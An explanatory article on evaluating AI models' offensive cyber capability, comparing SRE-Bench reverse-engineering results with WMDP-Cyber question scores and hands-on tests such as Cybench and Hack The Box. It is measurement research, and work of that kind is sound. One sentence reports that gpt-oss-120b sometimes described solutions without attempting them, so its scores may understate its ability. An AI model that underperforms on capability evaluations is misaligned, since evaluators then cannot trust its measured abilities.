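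Compiler optimisation, which usually makes a program harder for people to read, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 0.08 points out of 6. Removing the names lowered it by 0.48 points, and protection lowered it by 2.19. GPT-5.5 lost more than half its score when the names were missing. The researchers conclude that agents depend on names much more than on analysing individual instructions.

The tools could be part of the explanation. According to Vals AI, disassembly and decompilation appear in nearly every run, and a decompiler can hide some effects of optimisation but can't restore a deleted name. The task may matter too, since success did fall with optimisation when Kohli and colleagues had models recover the source code of single functions. The SRE-Bench result therefore isn't good evidence that the optimisation level is unimportant when writing assembly items.

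### Size and familiarity

Were large, private programs worth 5,000 hours of work? To find out, the researchers gave two of the models three different compressors, each compiled in the same eight ways without protection:

| Compressor | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 and $1.60 |
| gzip with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 and $2.78 |
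| New, full size | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $31.45 and $24.37 |

The source code of gzip, a widely used compression program, has been public for decades. The researchers conclude that the models recognised gzip and could skip much of the analysis. That is plausible, but some of the difference in difficulty may also come from gzip being simpler than the full-size compressor, which combines six modified compression algorithms with error correction. A cleaner test would compare gzip with an unfamiliar program of the same size and complexity.

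The result for the small compressor is more relevant to multiple-choice tests. At 1,100 lines, it is far longer than the code in an ordinary question, yet both models solved it every time. They differed only on the full-size program. Eight builds of one program are a small sample, but the gap was even wider across the whole benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the binaries and GPT-5.5 only 3.8%. Two models could both get nearly full marks on short snippets and still differ this much on real programs.

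### From 31.5% to 88.0%

The August scores are already out of date. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, that the model solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench on one attempt and 99.2% within four. These figures count only binaries on which the model completed all six tasks.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% on one attempt, but the same model scored 31.5% in August. The difference comes from the test conditions. In August the model had its safeguards on and was limited to 500 steps and six hours. A revised version of *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* adds a second test, in which the model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without safeguards or a budget limit. It solved 55.8%, almost the same as OpenAI's figure.

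OpenAI's table also lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%. Opus 5 got that under the August conditions, so the score is comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 31.5% but not with the other two.

GPT-6 Astra also did well under the August conditions, fully solving 82.3% of the 181 binaries on which it had a gradable run. If the other 81 counted as failures, the figure would be 57%. Protection had roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score but had little effect on GPT-6 Astra's, which averaged 5.73 points out of 6 on the protected binaries that could be graded.

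The 99.2% needs more careful interpretation than the 88.0% because it counts a binary as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Astra solved 191 binaries on all four attempts, 69 on only some and 2 on none. For the 69, the marking software identified the successful attempts afterwards. An analyst with an unknown program has no such software, and the test didn't measure whether the model could tell which of its answers were correct.

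### The same models on questions and hands-on tasks

No one seems to have published WMDP-Cyber and SRE-Bench scores for the same models. The closest comparison is in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* of May 2026, which gives WMDP-Cyber scores and results from three hands-on tests for four open models from 2025, including Meta's own Code World Model (CWM).

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. Hack The Box is a training platform with computers to break into, and the testers used ten of them. The last test has 12 private challenges in which the model must exploit a flaw in a compiled program. The models had ten attempts at each challenge.

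| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench | Hack The Box, average share of steps completed | Exploit challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% | 2 of 12 |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% | 1 of 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% | 2 of 12 |

The four models rank in nearly the same order on Hack The Box as on the WMDP-Cyber questions, but on Cybench the order is reversed, with the best model on the questions last and the worst first. The margins of error on WMDP-Cyber are about 2 points, so the questions only separate Llama and Qwen from the other two models, and Hack The Box divides them into the same pairs. The exploit challenges were too hard for all four models, so the results can't be used to rank them.

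The format of the Hack The Box test may explain why its results agree with those from the multiple-choice questions. The testers told each model which types of vulnerability the computer had and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, they gave it the correct result and let it continue. This made a long task more like a series of separate questions. On Cybench, the models had to find the steps themselves.

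Chance could also explain both results. Two unrelated tests would put four models in the same order one time in 24, and the gap between 7 and 11 challenges out of 40 is small. gpt-oss-120b sometimes described how to solve a challenge without attempting it, so its hands-on scores may understate what it can do. Much of the comparison also isn't about reading code. Only 44% of WMDP-Cyber items include artifacts, and *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* counts only six Cybench challenges that involve reverse engineering.

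The size of the scores is more informative than their order. Llama 4 Maverick answered 70.5% of the questions correctly but solved 17.5% of the Cybench challenges, and none of the four models fully broke into any of the computers. On the exploit challenges, the testers found that models used debugging tools too little and guessed too much. Written questions can't reveal that habit because the solver has no debugger to use.

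A comparison across more models would help, but none seems to exist, and recent WMDP-Cyber scores are hard to find. OpenAI lists five cyber security results for GPT-6 Astra, all from hands-on tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* uses two other benchmarks for cyber security and includes WMDP only in its section on biology and chemistry. The scores in the table are therefore among the most recent available, even though they come from models well behind today's best.

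### What a low score shows

Li and colleagues treat a low WMDP score as a sign that a model lacks knowledge, but they don't treat a high score as proof that it is dangerous. To support their reading of low scores, they tested whether unlearning the WMDP material also removed more hazardous knowledge. This test provides evidence about models that have gone through unlearning, but it doesn't cover a model that scores badly because of how the testers collected its answers.

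This is a serious possibility for code items, because top-logit scoring doesn't let a model trace a long loop. A model that fails on a loop adding the numbers from 1,000 down to 1 could get the correct answer, 500,500, with no extra knowledge if it were allowed to run the code.

Tools can make up for gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that doesn't know that protocol number 06 means TCP will fail the packet item from the first section, but with TShark it only has to read the decoded field.

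SRE-Bench shows how large the effect of test conditions can be. OpenAI's models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much work they do before they finish. The researchers varied it in the test without a budget limit:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved on one attempt | GPT-6 Astra, fully solved on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 5.8% | 72.2% |
| High | 16.7% | 74.7% |
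| Extra high | 41.2% | 77.7% |
| Maximum | 55.8% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 29,000 tokens per attempt at medium effort and 242,000 at maximum effort, where its score was nearly ten times as high. A tester who tried only medium effort would have concluded that the model was very poor at reverse engineering.

These were long agent tasks, so the numbers don't carry over to multiple-choice items. Nobody seems to have published scores for the code items in WMDP-Cyber with and without written reasoning, which would test the claim directly. For now, a low top-logit score on those items shows that a model can't give the answer straight away, but it is weak evidence that the model couldn't analyse the code with more time and a debugger. A low score is stronger evidence of inability when the questions are prose ones about obscure facts, or when the model had room to reason.

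### What a high score shows

The other half of the claim is better supported. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored fairly high, but its hands-on performance was weak.

A model that can do the individual steps of a long task may still fail at the task. If a job has 20 steps that depend on each other, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish the job only 36% of the time. An agent can do better by testing its results and going back when something doesn't fit, as the analyst did with the debugger. How well it does this may matter more than whether it gets 90% or 95% of short items right.

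A high score on short code items also doesn't establish how well a model can analyse real programs. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber security in the company's own risk framework, and that model would presumably do very well on such items. But GPT-5.5 might do very well on them too, and it fully solved only 10 of the 262 binaries in SRE-Bench.
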